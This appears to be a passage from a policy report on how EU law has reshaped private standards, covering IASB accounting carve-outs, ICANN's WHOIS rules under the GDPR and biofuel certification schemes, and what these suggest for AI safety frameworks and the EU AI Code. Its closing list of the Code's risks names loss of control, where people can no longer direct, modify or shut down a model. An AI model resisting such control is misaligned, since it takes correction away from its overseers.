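The threat of common specifications looks weaker for high-risk systems. The standards were late, and the rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The legislature postponed the rules instead of relying on common specifications to fill the gap. The new dates are December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus lists the late standards as one reason, along with delays to common specifications and to the appointment of national authorities. Standards bodies that expect the legislature to postpone the law have less reason to fear the Commission's own specifications.

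The Commission may also find such rules hard to write. Governments often leave rule-making to private bodies because they lack the expertise and staff, which also makes it hard for them to take the work back. For frontier models, the EU Code makes the threat of such rules more believable, since the Commission now has a detailed text it could start from.

### Whose wording gets into the text

Bradford's account depends on the size of a region's market. The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli found that economic power matters much less inside the bodies that write international standards. They surveyed more than 2,000 companies and conducted over 200 interviews about ISO, the IEC and the body that writes international accounting standards. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises their book, *The New Global Rulers* (2011).

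Büthe and Mattli argue that a country's influence depends on how well its domestic organisations fit the international ones. Companies and other interested groups need to hear about a new project early and speak with a single voice while the committee is drafting. European standards bodies handle both well for products, but American ones do not. In finance, the reverse is true. Büthe and Mattli's chapter on ISO and the IEC, *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, attributes greater influence to coordination and a clear hierarchy among a country's own institutions.

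If this still holds, Europe should have more influence over ISO and IEC standards for AI than its share of the AI industry would suggest. A legal request from the Commission may add to that advantage, because it gives European experts a shared list of requirements before the international committee starts work. The theory is less useful for company frameworks, which a single company writes without agreeing a national position, and for the EU Code, on which American developers could comment directly.

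In *Voluntary Disruptions* (2018), a book about financial regulation, the political scientists Abraham Newman and Elliot Posner argue that international soft law, meaning nonbinding standards and guidelines, can change who wins later arguments over binding rules. They say it does this by giving some groups a respected text to cite for their position and by creating new places to negotiate, with new participants.

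Both processes are visible in AI. When California's legislators made frameworks compulsory, they could cite the developers' own frameworks as industry best practice, which made it harder to call the requirement unreasonable. The EU Code has created a taskforce in which signatories regularly discuss the Code's meaning with the AI Office. Prović describes the Code more as a way of adding legal weight to existing international norms than as an attempt to export European rules. A developer that rewrites its framework to match the Code may therefore be adopting a stricter version of ideas that developers helped to create. However, Newman and Posner's cases come from finance, where public officials wrote much of the soft law. AI developers wrote frameworks about their own conduct, so they may gain more from these processes than banks did.

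The table sets out the changes to expect from each device.

| Device | Who drafts the change | What the author gains | What the author risks | Parts of the text likely to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the text counts as proof | Standards committees, or independent experts for the EU Code | The text becomes the easiest way to comply | The authority rejects the text or writes its own | Scope and evidence |
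| A legislature adopts the text but can refuse parts | The private body, in negotiation with the legislature | Users who cannot leave | A second official version | Disputed rules, definitions and the body's governance |
| An authority recognises private schemes | The scheme's owner | Customers who need the certificate | Loss of recognition, or cheaper competitors | Scope and audit evidence, with pressure on anything above the legal minimum |
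| The law forbids what the rule requires | The private body, often at short notice | Nothing directly | Members stop following its rules | The conflicting clause |
| A company must publish and follow its own rules | The company | Freedom to choose most of the content | Penalties for false statements or broken promises | Broader scope, narrower definitions, more cautious promises and procedures for exceptions |

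## How did European law change international accounting standards?

The EU made a set of private accounting standards binding and kept the power to refuse parts of it. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), a private body in London, writes rules for how companies report their profits, assets and debts. When it replaced an older committee in 2001, few large economies required companies to follow these rules. American companies used national rules called US GAAP, and most European countries had their own rules.

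### The 2002 Regulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1606/2002* (2002) required EU companies with shares or bonds on a regulated European market to use international accounting standards from 2005. The requirement covered their consolidated accounts, which combine a parent company and its subsidiaries. Member states could allow some companies to wait until 2007.

IASB standards do not become EU law automatically. Mondo Visione's *IAS 39 Financial Instruments* (2005), a copy of the Commission's own explanation from 2004, gives the steps:

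1. The IASB issues a standard.
2. EFRAG, a private advisory group that includes auditors, analysts and company representatives, assesses its technical quality.
3. The Commission makes a proposal to the European Parliament and to a committee of member states.
4. The committee votes by qualified majority, and the Parliament gives its opinion.
5. The Commission decides whether the standard applies in the EU.

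The Commission may adopt a standard only if it is compatible with a "true and fair view" of a company's finances, serves the "European public good", and produces information that is understandable, relevant, reliable and comparable. The public-good test is broad enough to cover many economic objections. Under the Regulation's preamble, the Commission should also consider competitive disadvantages for European companies when it comments on IASB drafts. The EU could therefore press for changes while the IASB was still writing a standard, and the IASB knew that the EU might refuse to adopt the final version.

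### The two refusals of 2004

The first serious conflict was over IAS 39, the standard for loans, bonds, derivatives and other financial instruments. Under IAS 39, companies value some instruments at fair value, the price they would fetch today, so a fall in the market immediately reduces reported profit or equity. Companies value others at amortised cost, roughly the original amount adjusted for repayments and interest. They record a loss on these only when a specific event, such as a missed payment, shows that they may not get their money back.

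On 19 November 2004 the Commission adopted IAS 39 without two groups of provisions and added no text of its own. It argued that it could refuse part of a standard if that part was distinct and the rest worked without it.

One carve-out concerned the full fair value option, which let a company choose to measure any financial asset or liability at fair value when first recording it. The European Central Bank and banking supervisors had objected to the option, and EU company law already barred companies from valuing their own debt this way. Suppose a bank has borrowed 100 by issuing bonds, and investors begin to doubt that it will repay. The bonds might then trade at 90, and the bank could report a gain of 10 because its finances had got worse.

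This carve-out lasted a year. The IASB narrowed the option in June 2005, and the Commission adopted the new version that November, effective from the start of 2005, according to the accounting news service IAS Plus' *EC eliminates fair value option 'carve-out'* (2005). But the Commission itself recorded that the IASB had proposed restricting the option in April 2004, seven months before the carve-out. The EU's refusal may have sped up the change, but the supervisors' objections had already started it.

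The other carve-out concerned hedge accounting. Banks often lend at fixed rates and use derivatives to protect themselves against changes in interest rates. They report the derivatives at fair value but most loans and deposits at amortised cost, so reported profit can swing even when the bank's overall position is stable. Hedge accounting removes these swings by accounting for the derivatives and the items they hedge together. Many European banks wanted to use it for core deposits, the money that customers can withdraw at any time but usually leave for years. The Commission deleted the provisions of IAS 39 that prevented this.

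A bank could still follow the full standard, and member states could require it to. A banking witness named Picot told the House of Commons Treasury Committee (2008) that British banks used the full version. So the EU had created a more permissive version, mainly for the banks that wanted it. Companies that used this version had to state that they followed the standards "as adopted by the EU".

The Commission called both carve-outs temporary and expected the IASB to improve the hedging rules by autumn 2005. More than twenty years later, the hedging carve-out is still in force and European banks use it widely, according to EFRAG's *Draft Comment Letter* (2026). In December 2025 the IASB proposed a new model that would let companies include customer deposits when they account for interest rate risk. It also asked whether the model would justify withdrawing what remains of IAS 39, including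 the hedging rules that the EU altered (IASB's *Risk Mitigation Accounting* (2025)). The comment period runs until 30 November 2026 (EFRAG (2026)).

The proposal would give European banks some of what they wanted in 2004, though companies in many other countries had also found the old rules difficult. EFRAG calls the new model significantly complex, and the Europeans it consulted disagree about when to withdraw IAS 39.

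### An amendment in about a week

The American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, and the prices of many bank assets fell. US GAAP let banks move some assets out of fair value in rare circumstances, while IAS 39 mostly did not. EU leaders complained that this put European banks at a disadvantage and asked for what IAS Plus' *Amendments to IAS 39 & IFRS 7* (2008) calls a "level playing field".

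The IASB normally publishes a draft and invites comments before it changes a standard. In October 2008 the Trustees who oversee it let it suspend this procedure. Murrall, who represented British investment managers and observed the IASB's meeting, told the Treasury Committee that the board had discussed an eight-day consultation but decided against it. On 13 October the IASB issued an amendment that let banks reclassify many assets. The work took about one week, according to a KPMG briefing in The Philippine Star, *Reclassification of financial assets* (2008). EFRAG sent its advice to the Commission on 14 October, also without consulting the public (EFRAG's *IAS 39 and IFRS 7 Amendments*), and the Commission had approved the change by 16 October (IAS Plus' *EC endorses IAS 39 reclassification amendment* (2008)).

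*Fair Value Reclassifications of Financial Assets during the Financial Crisis* (Bischof, Brüggemann and Daske, 2017) gives an example of what the amendment allowed. On 1 July a bank has 100 of unrealised gains on its bonds. By 30 September the bonds have lost 100 in value, which eliminates the gains. In October the bank reclassifies the bonds with effect from 1 July, and the 100 of gains stays in its accounts. Banks could backdate reclassifications this way until 1 November, so they knew which losses they would avoid before they decided whether to reclassify.

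Sir David Tweedie, the IASB's chairman, explained the decision to the Treasury Committee in November. The Commission had told him that legislation for another carve-out was ready, according to Accountancy Age's *Tweedie nearly quit after fair value change*. He believed the United States would then have given up on a common set of standards. In late 2007 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had stopped requiring foreign companies to reconcile their accounts with US GAAP, but only if they used the standards exactly as the IASB issued them. It was also considering the standards for American companies, and a second European version put both steps at risk.

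Tweedie also objected to the content of the Commission's draft. In testimony reported by the finance magazine CFO, he said it would have let banks reclassify loans without proper controls or disclosures. By making the change itself, the IASB could require banks to disclose the fair value of what they had reclassified, so a careful investor could reverse the effect.

Tweedie had an interest in making the threat sound impossible to resist, because he faced questions about whether he had been "spineless", as Compliance Week reported. But other witnesses also described heavy pressure from the EU, and the Commission approved the amendment within three days. Two weeks after the amendment, the Commission asked for changes on three more points (IAS Plus' *EC asks IASB to amend IAS 39* (2008)). Murrall told MPs that these changes would move the international rules away from US GAAP, although the first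 change had moved them closer to it.

### What banks did with the option

The published version of *Asset Reclassifications and Bank Recapitalization During the Financial Crisis*, by Bischof and his co-authors, covers 302 listed banks in 39 countries. Of these, 124 reclassified assets in their 2008 accounts. For 82 of those 124, the change protected regulatory capital, the shareholders' money that supervisors require a bank to hold against losses.

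The total benefit was €19.1 billion, about 9% of the capital that the banks raised or protected that year through all the measures in the study. Government support was more than five times as large.

| Measure | Effect on capital in 2008 (€ billion) | Effect on capital in 2009 (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Government support | 107.8 | 119.2 |
| Lower provisions for bad loans | 35.8 | 54.5 |
| Selling shares to investors | 29.7 | 24.3 |
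| Recognising deferred tax assets | 23.7 | 14.6 |
| Reclassifying assets | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Selling assets | 3.6 | 19.1 |

Only eight banks gained capital from reclassification in 2009. The paper attributes the drop to the end of backdating, because banks then had to decide whether to reclassify without knowing whether prices would recover.

Banks with the thinnest capital cushions were the most likely to use the option. A bank's share price fell by about 1% when it announced that it would reclassify assets, unless it announced other support at the same time. Banks that reclassified were also in worse condition in later years, but the accounting choice may not have been the cause, since they were weaker to begin with. Banks that governments were unlikely to let fail made less use of the option to protect their capital, according to *The IFRS Option to Reclassify Financial Assets out of Fair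 Value*. Still, EU securities regulators found that 61 of 100 large European financial companies reclassified assets in 2008 (IAS Plus' *CESR's report on reclassification of financial instruments* (2009)).

The 2004 carve-outs had changed the rules only for companies reporting under EU law, but in 2008 the EU got the IASB to change the international text, so banks with no connection to European law could also use the amendment. In the bank study, 63 of the 124 banks that reclassified assets were outside the EU, including nine in the Philippines and eight each in Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan, which had its own version of IAS 39, adopted the amendment on 17 October, four days after the IASB issued it.

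### Public authorities gain a formal role

Before 2009 the IASB answered to its Trustees, and no public authority supervised either, whereas the SEC supervised the American standard-setter. In January 2009 the Trustees agreed to create a Monitoring Board of public authorities (IASC Foundation's *Trustees enhance public accountability through new Monitoring Board* (2009)). Its members include the European Commission, the SEC and Japan's Financial Services Agency, and authorities from Brazil and South Korea joined later. The Board approves new Trustees and checks that Trustees do their job, but it has no vote on accounting standards.

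A review of the organisation's constitution had already proposed a monitoring group before the October amendment, according to one submission to an IASB roundtable in November 2008 (IFRS Foundation, 2008). The same submission criticised the lack of consultation and asked for the group to be set up as soon as possible. Pressure from Europe probably made an existing plan more urgent.

The Monitoring Board gave the Commission a formal position, shared with the SEC and others. Haddrill, a witness from the insurance industry, had told the Treasury Committee that the IASB would remain exposed to "bullying" until it had solid legal standing. He said governments could only accept its standards or carve out parts of them, which polarised every dispute. The Monitoring Board gave governments another place to raise objections, but it did not give the IASB legal standing, and the EU kept its power to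 refuse the standards.

### The EU wrote its own sustainability standards

In 2021 the IASB's parent organisation, now called the IFRS Foundation, created the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The two boards have the same Trustees and Monitoring Board (IFRS Foundation's *Trustees and Monitoring Board agree updated MoU* (2023)). In 2022 the EU passed a directive that required large companies to follow a separate set of standards, the European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS), although it could have adopted the ISSB's standards and refused the parts it disliked. EFRAG drafts the ESRS, and the Commission adopts them as law.

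The main disagreement is about what a company has to report. Suppose a factory pollutes a river. If fines or clean-up costs could significantly reduce the company's profits, investors need to know, and both sets of standards call for disclosure. If the pollution harms people downstream but is unlikely to cost the company anything, the ESRS can still require the company to report it, while the ISSB's standards do not. The European approach is called double materiality, because a subject can matter either for its effect on the company or for the company's effect on the world.

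The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023, and the Commission adopted the first ESRS a month later. The ISSB continued to focus on investors. In May 2024, the ISSB and EFRAG published guidance to help companies apply both sets of standards without doing the same work twice. This cooperation, called interoperability, aligns definitions and calculations where the two sets overlap, but does not resolve the disagreement about the river.

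The EU then reduced its own requirements. Changes that took effect in March 2026 removed more than 80% of the companies from the directive's scope, according to EY (2026). On 3 July the Commission adopted shorter standards, which keep double materiality (EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting* (2026)). They cut more than 60% of the mandatory disclosures, according to *Commission adopts revised ESRS text* by the European Outdoor Group, a trade association. The adoption gave the Parliament and Council up to three months to reject the new standards, which would first be compulsory for financial years starting in 2027.

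Some of the changes bring the ESRS closer to the ISSB's standards, for example on which greenhouse gas emissions a company counts as its own. Others let companies leave out information that the ISSB requires (Mondaq's *EFRAG delivers simplified ESRS to EU Commission*). A company that follows the ESRS therefore does not automatically comply with the ISSB's standards, as the Belgian auditors' institute IBR-IRE points out. Europe's stock exchanges are now asking for international recognition of ESRS reports (FESE), which a single standard would have provided.

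### Why the results differed

In 2008 the EU had strong leverage over the IASB because it was the most important user of the IASB's standards, and a second carve-out would have made them less attractive elsewhere. It had no such leverage over the ISSB because, having decided to write its own sustainability standards, it could not threaten to reject parts of the ISSB's.

Timing influenced that decision. In 2002 the EU wanted one set of accounting rules by 2005, and the IASB already had one. Twenty years later, the EU passed its sustainability directive before the ISSB had finished its first standard. Waiting for the ISSB would have delayed the law for a standard that was unlikely to include double materiality.

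The position of the United States also helped the EU in accounting. The EU was asking for something American banks already had, so agreeing would also bring the IASB's standards closer to US GAAP. The hope that America would adopt the international standards made the threat of another carve-out more serious. In sustainability, the SEC's only major attempt at a rule was a 2024 climate rule written for investors, which it stopped defending in court a year later, so adopting double materiality would have moved the ISSB further from American practice. The ISSB might have stayed focused on investors anyway, since that was its purpose from the start.

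The two European positions also differed in how much they demanded. The 2008 amendment gave banks an option they could ignore, so other countries had little reason to resist it. Double materiality would have required companies around the world to collect and publish new information. Two cases are too few to tell how much of the difference in outcome came from the legal device and how much from the burden of what the EU wanted.

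### Where AI developers differ from the IASB

The IASB resembles ISO and the IEC much more than it resembles a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI. It writes one text for thousands of companies, and a separate European version makes that text less useful to all of them. An AI developer writes a safety framework for itself, so if Europe requires something different, it can publish a second document without making the first less useful. The threat of a separate European version, which worked on Tweedie, would probably not work on a developer.

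The EU has more direct power over AI developers than it had over the IASB, because it can fine developers. The IASB had no duties under the 2002 Regulation, so the EU could not fine it for writing a bad standard and had to persuade or threaten it instead.

Banks that disliked IAS 39 also needed someone else to change it, so they went to their governments, whereas a developer can edit its own framework if it finds it too strict. The accounting case suggests that regional law can loosen a private standard as well as tighten it, but a developer might loosen its framework without any political pressure. The effect would also be harder to measure. Researchers could put the accounting change at €19.1 billion because the IASB made banks disclose what they had reclassified, but a developer's accounts would contain no comparable figure if it weakened a promise to pause training.

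## What happened to private rules on domain names and biofuels?

The IASB could bargain with the EU because the EU wanted changes to a particular text. ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, is the American non-profit that coordinates internet domain names worldwide. It had much less room to negotiate when its contracts conflicted with the GDPR, a general privacy law. Biofuel certification schemes, by contrast, gained customers because of European law.

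### A contract that required what the law restricted

ICANN applies its rules to the industry through contracts. It authorises companies called registries to run domain endings such as .org, and accredits registrars, such as GoDaddy, to sell individual names. ICANN's general counsel, quoted in World IP Review's *ICANN asks German court for GDPR clarity over Whois*, said that its contracts required more than 2,500 registries and registrars to collect data about the people who registered names.

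For each domain name, a registrar had to collect the registrant's name, postal address, email address and phone number, as well as details for an administrative contact and a technical contact. Anyone could look up these records for free through a service called WHOIS, unless the registrant used a privacy service that substituted its own details.

The GDPR, which took effect on 25 May 2018, lets a company collect only the personal data it needs for specified purposes. It also covers companies outside Europe that serve people there. Publishing the home address of everyone who registers a family website is hard to justify under those rules. *GDPR and domain names* (Pearson, Gerlach and colleagues, 2018) reports that ICANN asked Europe's privacy regulators for a moratorium and they refused.

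On 17 May, eight days before the deadline, ICANN's board adopted an emergency replacement. Under ICANN's *Temporary Specification for gTLD Registration Data* (2018), registrars still collected all the data but hid most personal details from the public. People with a legitimate reason could ask a registrar for the hidden data, and anyone could contact a registrant through an anonymised email address or web form.

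Companies had to hide the data only where the GDPR required it, but they could hide it worldwide if that was commercially reasonable or if separating the records was not technically possible. They also did not have to distinguish records about people from records about companies, although the GDPR protects only people. ICANN normally makes policy through long negotiations among registrars, businesses, governments and other groups. *ICANN approves messy, unfinished Whois policy* (Murphy, 2018) reports that ICANN had never before used its contractual power to impose a policy from the top down.

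### ICANN loses in Bonn

EPAG, a German registrar in the Tucows group, thought the emergency rules did not go far enough and announced that it would stop collecting administrative and technical contacts. ICANN asked the Regional Court of Bonn for an injunction to make EPAG keep collecting them, arguing that the contacts were essential for dealing with crime and security incidents.

The court refused to issue an injunction on 30 May, five days after the GDPR took effect. As Pearson and colleagues explain, it noted that registrants could already enter their own details for all three contacts, so the additional data could not be necessary. It also held that the contract did not bind EPAG where it contradicted the law. According to ICANN (2018), a higher court in Cologne also refused, finding no urgent need for an injunction, and did not decide what the GDPR required. ICANN therefore had no way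 to make EPAG comply while the legal question remained open.

The emergency rules could last only a year, so ICANN kept their content in force through an interim policy while its community negotiated a permanent one. ICANN published the permanent policy in February 2024. It implements 34 recommendations and changes 20 other policies and procedures (ICANN, 2024). It took effect on 21 August 2025, more than seven years after the emergency rules.

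The current version of ICANN's *Registration Data Policy* (2026) removes every requirement to collect an administrative contact and makes the technical contact optional. Registrars everywhere may now follow EPAG's practice, which ICANN had gone to court to stop. The operative rules do not mention the GDPR. Under them, a company must hide personal data where "applicable law" requires it and may hide more for any commercially reasonable purpose. The company may consider a registrant's location but does not have to.

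So European law changed the text of the worldwide rules, but mainly by removing duties and adding options. Whether someone in Brazil or Japan gained any privacy depended on how their registrar used those options.

### How many companies hid data worldwide

*From WHOIS to WHOWAS*, a 2021 security conference paper by Lu, Liu and colleagues, measured those choices. It used 1.2 billion WHOIS records that a security company had collected between January 2018 and December 2019, covering 267 million domain names. About 12% of the names had registrants in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway.

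Lu and colleagues identified hidden records by their similarity, because companies marked hidden data with so many phrases and in so many languages that a search for the word "redacted" would have missed much of it. If a company replaces every name and address with the same phrase, its records form large clusters, whereas real names and addresses vary. Their program measured the weekly share of each company's records that fell outside such clusters, and used name-recognition software to catch clusters that contained a real person's details. In a test, it correctly classified all 20 companies whose records the researchers had also checked by hand.

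The main analysis covered 143 large providers (89 registrars and 54 registries) that had enough European records to follow weekly. Of these, 124 hid almost all the personal data in those records, nine hid part of it, and ten hid little or none. Only two registrars had hidden data at scale before ICANN published its emergency rules, but 100 of the 124 had finished by the time the GDPR took effect. The change was so sudden and so close to the deadline that there is little doubt the law caused it.

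Lu and colleagues could compare the treatment of European and other registrants at 88 of the 124 providers. Eighty hid both groups' data, and eight, all registrars, hid only the Europeans' data. The paper reports that 64.5% of providers protected everyone, which is 80 out of all 124. Of the 88 where the comparison was possible, 91% did.

A large registrar told the researchers that it was easier to treat all records the same way. Companies had about a week to act and struggled to work out which data the GDPR covered, so they hid everything to be safe. They also expected other privacy laws, such as California's, and wanted to avoid doing the work twice.

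This is much stronger evidence for a worldwide effect than Frankenreiter found among websites, most of which limited at least some of their new GDPR protections to Europeans. The cost of keeping two versions explains part of the difference, but probably not all of it, since most WHOIS records include the registrant's country and eight registrars did separate European records from the rest. Registrars also risked a fine if they hid too little, whereas hiding too much did them very little harm, because the people who lost the data were mostly outsiders who had never paid for it.

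The registry for .us, the American country domain, was an exception. Lu and colleagues found more than 90% of its European records unprotected, and pointed to a 2005 decision by an American government agency that .us registrants' details should not be private. A company that faces a contrary rule at home has a reason not to apply the European rule everywhere.

### What investigators lost

Criminals often register hundreds of domain names at once, so they can switch to a new one whenever someone blocks the old one. Suppose an investigator finds a fake banking site and looks up its registrant's email address. If the same address appears on 300 other names, the investigator can block them before the criminals use them. Even a false name or address helps, as long as the criminals reuse it. When registrars replace the email address with a standard phrase, this method stops working.

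Aaron, Chapin and colleagues (2021), in *WHOIS Contact Data Availability and Registrant Classification Study*, estimated how much data disappeared from domains with generic endings such as .com:

| What WHOIS shows about the registrant | Before the GDPR | By January 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual identity | 75.7% of domains | 13.5% |
| Details of a privacy or proxy service | 24.3% | 29.2% |
| Details hidden by the registrar or registry | – | 57.3% |

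The study estimated that only about 11.5% of domains belonged to individuals whom the GDPR protects, so domain registration companies may have hidden five times as much data as necessary. Facebook, Microsoft and several anti-abuse groups funded the study but, according to the paper, had no influence on the findings. The excess is probably smaller than estimated, because the record for a company's domain can also contain an employee's name and email address, which are personal data.

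Weissinger, Piscitello and Wilson (2021), in *ICANN, GDPR, and the WHOIS*, surveyed investigators and other WHOIS users for two industry groups that fight online abuse. Of 277 respondents, two-thirds said they had become worse at detecting malicious domains, and 94% said the hidden data made it harder to investigate links between domains and the people behind them. Only 2% thought the new system was working. Roughly one in ten of the 2,500 to 4,000 people invited responded, and those with a complaint were probably more likely to. The survey shows that many specialists lost a useful tool, but not how much crime resulted.

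The security company Recorded Future looked for such an effect early on. Its *90 Days of GDPR* (2018) reported that spam had declined in the three months after the law took effect, as had new registrations under the domain endings that spammers use most. John Levine, who writes about internet policy, replied that nobody yet had the data to say whether or how the GDPR was affecting security. Spam volume is also a poor measure of how long it takes to trace a particular attacker.

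Registrars also reply that investigators can still ask for the data. Tucows' *Tiered Access update* reports that the company received just under 500 requests in 2025, down from just over 2,000 in 2018. One requester had sent most of the early requests. In the last four months of 2025, Tucows disclosed data in 60% of cases and refused in 6%. Tucows takes this as a sign that the system works. But fewer requests could also mean that investigators have given up, and a system that handles a few hundred requests a year can't replace searching millions of records.

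Results across the industry look worse. ICANN ran a central request service from November 2023 to November 2025. According to ICANN (2026), participating registrars approved 26% of requests in full and denied 55%. The rest were partly approved or concerned data that was already public.

The EU has since tried to repair some of the damage. Police forces and consumer brands, many of them American, lobbied EU member states heavily, according to DNS Research Federation. The NIS2 cybersecurity directive, in force since January 2023, requires member states to make registries and registrars publish registration data that is not personal. Registries and registrars must also answer requests for access within 72 hours, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman. ICANN's policy normally allows 30 days. In May 2026 ICANN added a 24-hour limit for emergencies such as threats to life,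 but it will apply only once ICANN can verify who is asking.

### Biofuel certificates gain legal value

Biofuels come from crops such as rapeseed, palm oil and sugar cane, or from waste such as used cooking oil. The EU's 2009 Renewable Energy Directive required each member state to get 10% of its transport energy from renewable sources by 2020. A biofuel counted towards the target only if it met two main criteria.

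The fuel had to produce at least 35% less greenhouse gas than fossil fuel, counting emissions from the field to the vehicle. The directive set the figure for fossil fuel at 83.8 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, so a biofuel could produce at most about 54.5 grams. The minimum saving later rose to 50%. The crop also could not come from land that had been primary forest, wetland or certain other protected types in January 2008.

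A fuel supplier in Rotterdam cannot easily check what a field in Argentina looked like in 2008. The directive therefore let the Commission recognise private certification schemes for up to five years at a time. If a supplier had a certificate from a recognised scheme, member states could not demand further proof on the points the scheme covered. Most biofuel on the EU market was certified this way, according to *Certifying biofuels* by UFOP, a German association that promotes oilseed crops.

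### European editions and new schemes

Groups of companies and campaigners had already set up sustainability schemes for several crops. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil dates from 2004, and similar bodies for soy and sugar cane followed. Their standards only partly matched the directive. The palm oil standard, for example, barred growers from clearing primary forest after November 2005, an earlier cutoff than the EU's, but required no minimum greenhouse gas saving.

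The three bodies kept their general standards and added European editions, called RSPO-RED, RTRS EU RED and Bonsucro EU. These editions added the 2008 land test, along with a method for calculating emissions and rules for tracking certified material through the supply chain. The method was especially important for soy biodiesel, because the directive gave it a default emissions saving of 31%, below the legal minimum, so producers needed their own figures to qualify. Growers who sold only to food companies could ignore the European editions.

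The directive also led to new schemes. International Sustainability and Carbon Certification (ISCC) started in Germany with government support and covered all crops as well as waste. German farming and biofuel associations created REDcert, and French industry groups created 2BSvs. Some companies, including the Spanish producer Abengoa, wrote schemes for their own supply chains. The Commission recognised the first seven schemes in July 2011 and had approved nearly twenty by 2016.

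### Did the strict schemes lose?

ISCC became the largest scheme, and REDcert and 2BSvs also gained large shares, mainly for crops grown in Europe. The European editions of the palm oil, soy and sugar cane standards certified much less fuel, as did the Roundtable on Sustainable Biofuels, probably the most demanding of the recognised schemes. Its general standard required a 50% greenhouse gas saving, compared with the legal minimum of 35%, and also covered food security, land rights and water. Fuel suppliers had little reason to pay for these extras, since drivers do not see which scheme certified their fuel.

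The market shares fit the idea that strict schemes lose customers, but convenience may have mattered as much as strictness. ISCC attracted customers even though it requires more than the law does, including some protection for workers. It started early and could cover a whole supply chain with one system, so a trader who handled rapeseed, palm oil and used cooking oil did not need three certificates. The crop roundtables could not offer this convenience, however strict or lenient they were.

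### What the auditors found

In *The EU system for the certification of sustainable biofuels* (Special Report 18/2016), the European Court of Auditors examined how the Commission chose and supervised the schemes. According to a 2016 summary of the same title by ETIP Bioenergy, a European industry and research group, the Court concluded that the system was "not fully reliable" and that the official figures on sustainable biofuel might be too high.

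UFOP's *Court of Auditors calls for EU commission to improve sustainability certification process* (2016) explains that the Commission had approved schemes based on their documents and had not monitored how they worked in practice. It had also not checked whether schemes had a complaints procedure. A scheme could therefore submit good rules and apply them badly, with little risk that the Commission would notice.

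Checks on waste were particularly weak. Fuel made from used cooking oil counted twice towards the 10% target, so a dishonest trader could profit by passing off fresh oil as used. Some recognised schemes lacked adequate procedures to catch this. In their press release, *Certifying biofuels*, the auditors recommended that schemes obtain better evidence of where waste came from, and that the Commission check whether each scheme's governance reduced conflicts of interest. Some schemes had only a few companies on their governing bodies, and those companies could benefit from lenient rules.

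The auditors also criticised what the certificates left out. Bergeson & Campbell's *European Court Of Auditors Releases Report On EU Biofuel Sustainability Certifications* (2016), a law firm's summary, lists working conditions and indirect land-use change among the gaps. Indirect land-use change happens when a farmer switches a field from food to fuel and someone elsewhere clears a forest to grow the missing food, but the fuel crop itself still passes the land test. The auditors accepted that this effect is hard to measure but said ignoring it undermined the system's relevance, according to Public Finance Focus' *Weak scheme supervision undermines EU biofuel target*.

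### Later laws

The EU had begun to respond before the auditors reported. A 2015 directive capped the fuel from food crops that could count towards the target at 7% of transport energy, and required recognised schemes to report to the Commission every year. The directive used a general cap to address indirect land-use change because an inspector who visits one plantation cannot see what happens to forests elsewhere.

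The 2018 version of the Renewable Energy Directive kept private certification but added public supervision. National authorities now oversee the firms that carry out the audits. The directive also lets the Commission set common rules for how schemes operate, and in 2022 it set detailed requirements on audits, governance, complaints and waste. In 2019, the Commission classified palm oil as a fuel crop with a high risk of indirect land-use change. Fuels made from such crops must stop counting towards the target by 2030 unless a producer can show that a particular batch avoids this risk.

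Legal recognition created the market for the schemes and later changed the schemes themselves. The common rules raised the minimum every scheme must meet, which limits how far a scheme can lower its auditing standards to win customers.

### What to expect for AI

The domain name case suggests that a company will apply a regional rule worldwide when it is costly to separate users by region and cheap to treat them all the same. It would also be costly to secure a model's weights separately for users in each region, but the security itself is expensive, so a developer has more reason than a registrar to do only what the law requires.

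A closer parallel would be a conflict between privacy law and a developer's promise to monitor its users. Suppose a company's safety framework says it will keep conversations for two years to detect attempts to build weapons, and a European regulator decides that it may keep them for only 30 days. The company might delete everyone's conversations after 30 days, particularly if it cannot reliably tell where users are. European law would then weaken the safety framework worldwide, and any resulting harm would fall mostly on people other than the developer.

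The biofuel case suggests that private rules will have regional editions where it is easy to keep one region's requirements separate. The palm oil, soy and sugar cane bodies could write a European supplement without changing their requirements for growers who sold elsewhere. An AI developer can do the same with a separate compliance document, and a standards body can add a European annex to an international standard.

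If governments accepted private audits of frontier developers as proof of compliance, developers might also move towards the least demanding recognised scheme. Publicity might restrain them more than it restrained fuel suppliers, because there are only a few frontier developers and journalists would notice which auditor each one hired. But publicity is less useful when outsiders cannot judge an audit's quality, which was also a problem with the biofuel schemes. The Commission recognised its first schemes in 2011 and adopted detailed common rules for their audits eleven years later. Leading AI developers replace their models within months, so a similar delay would leave many generations of models with audits of uncertain quality.

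## What does the EU Code ask for, and how much of it came from the companies?

The EU Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models carry systemic risk. The safety and security chapter covers the same topics as a voluntary safety framework, in far more detail than any of the American laws. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) divides this chapter into ten commitments and breaks each one into measures.

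### The framework and the four risks

A signatory starts by writing a framework. It must finish within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market.

The framework describes how the developer tests its models, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will add as models become more dangerous, and who is responsible for what. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, as long as it explains its assumptions.

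The AI Office gets an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days. The developer reviews the framework at least once a year, or sooner if something such as a serious incident casts doubt on it. In the review, the developer must list any times it broke the framework and explain why. Each new version comes with a changelog that gives the reasons for the changes.

Every signatory must assess four risks:

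- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes an attack or accident much easier to cause, or much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model helps people carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, for instance against power or water systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions.

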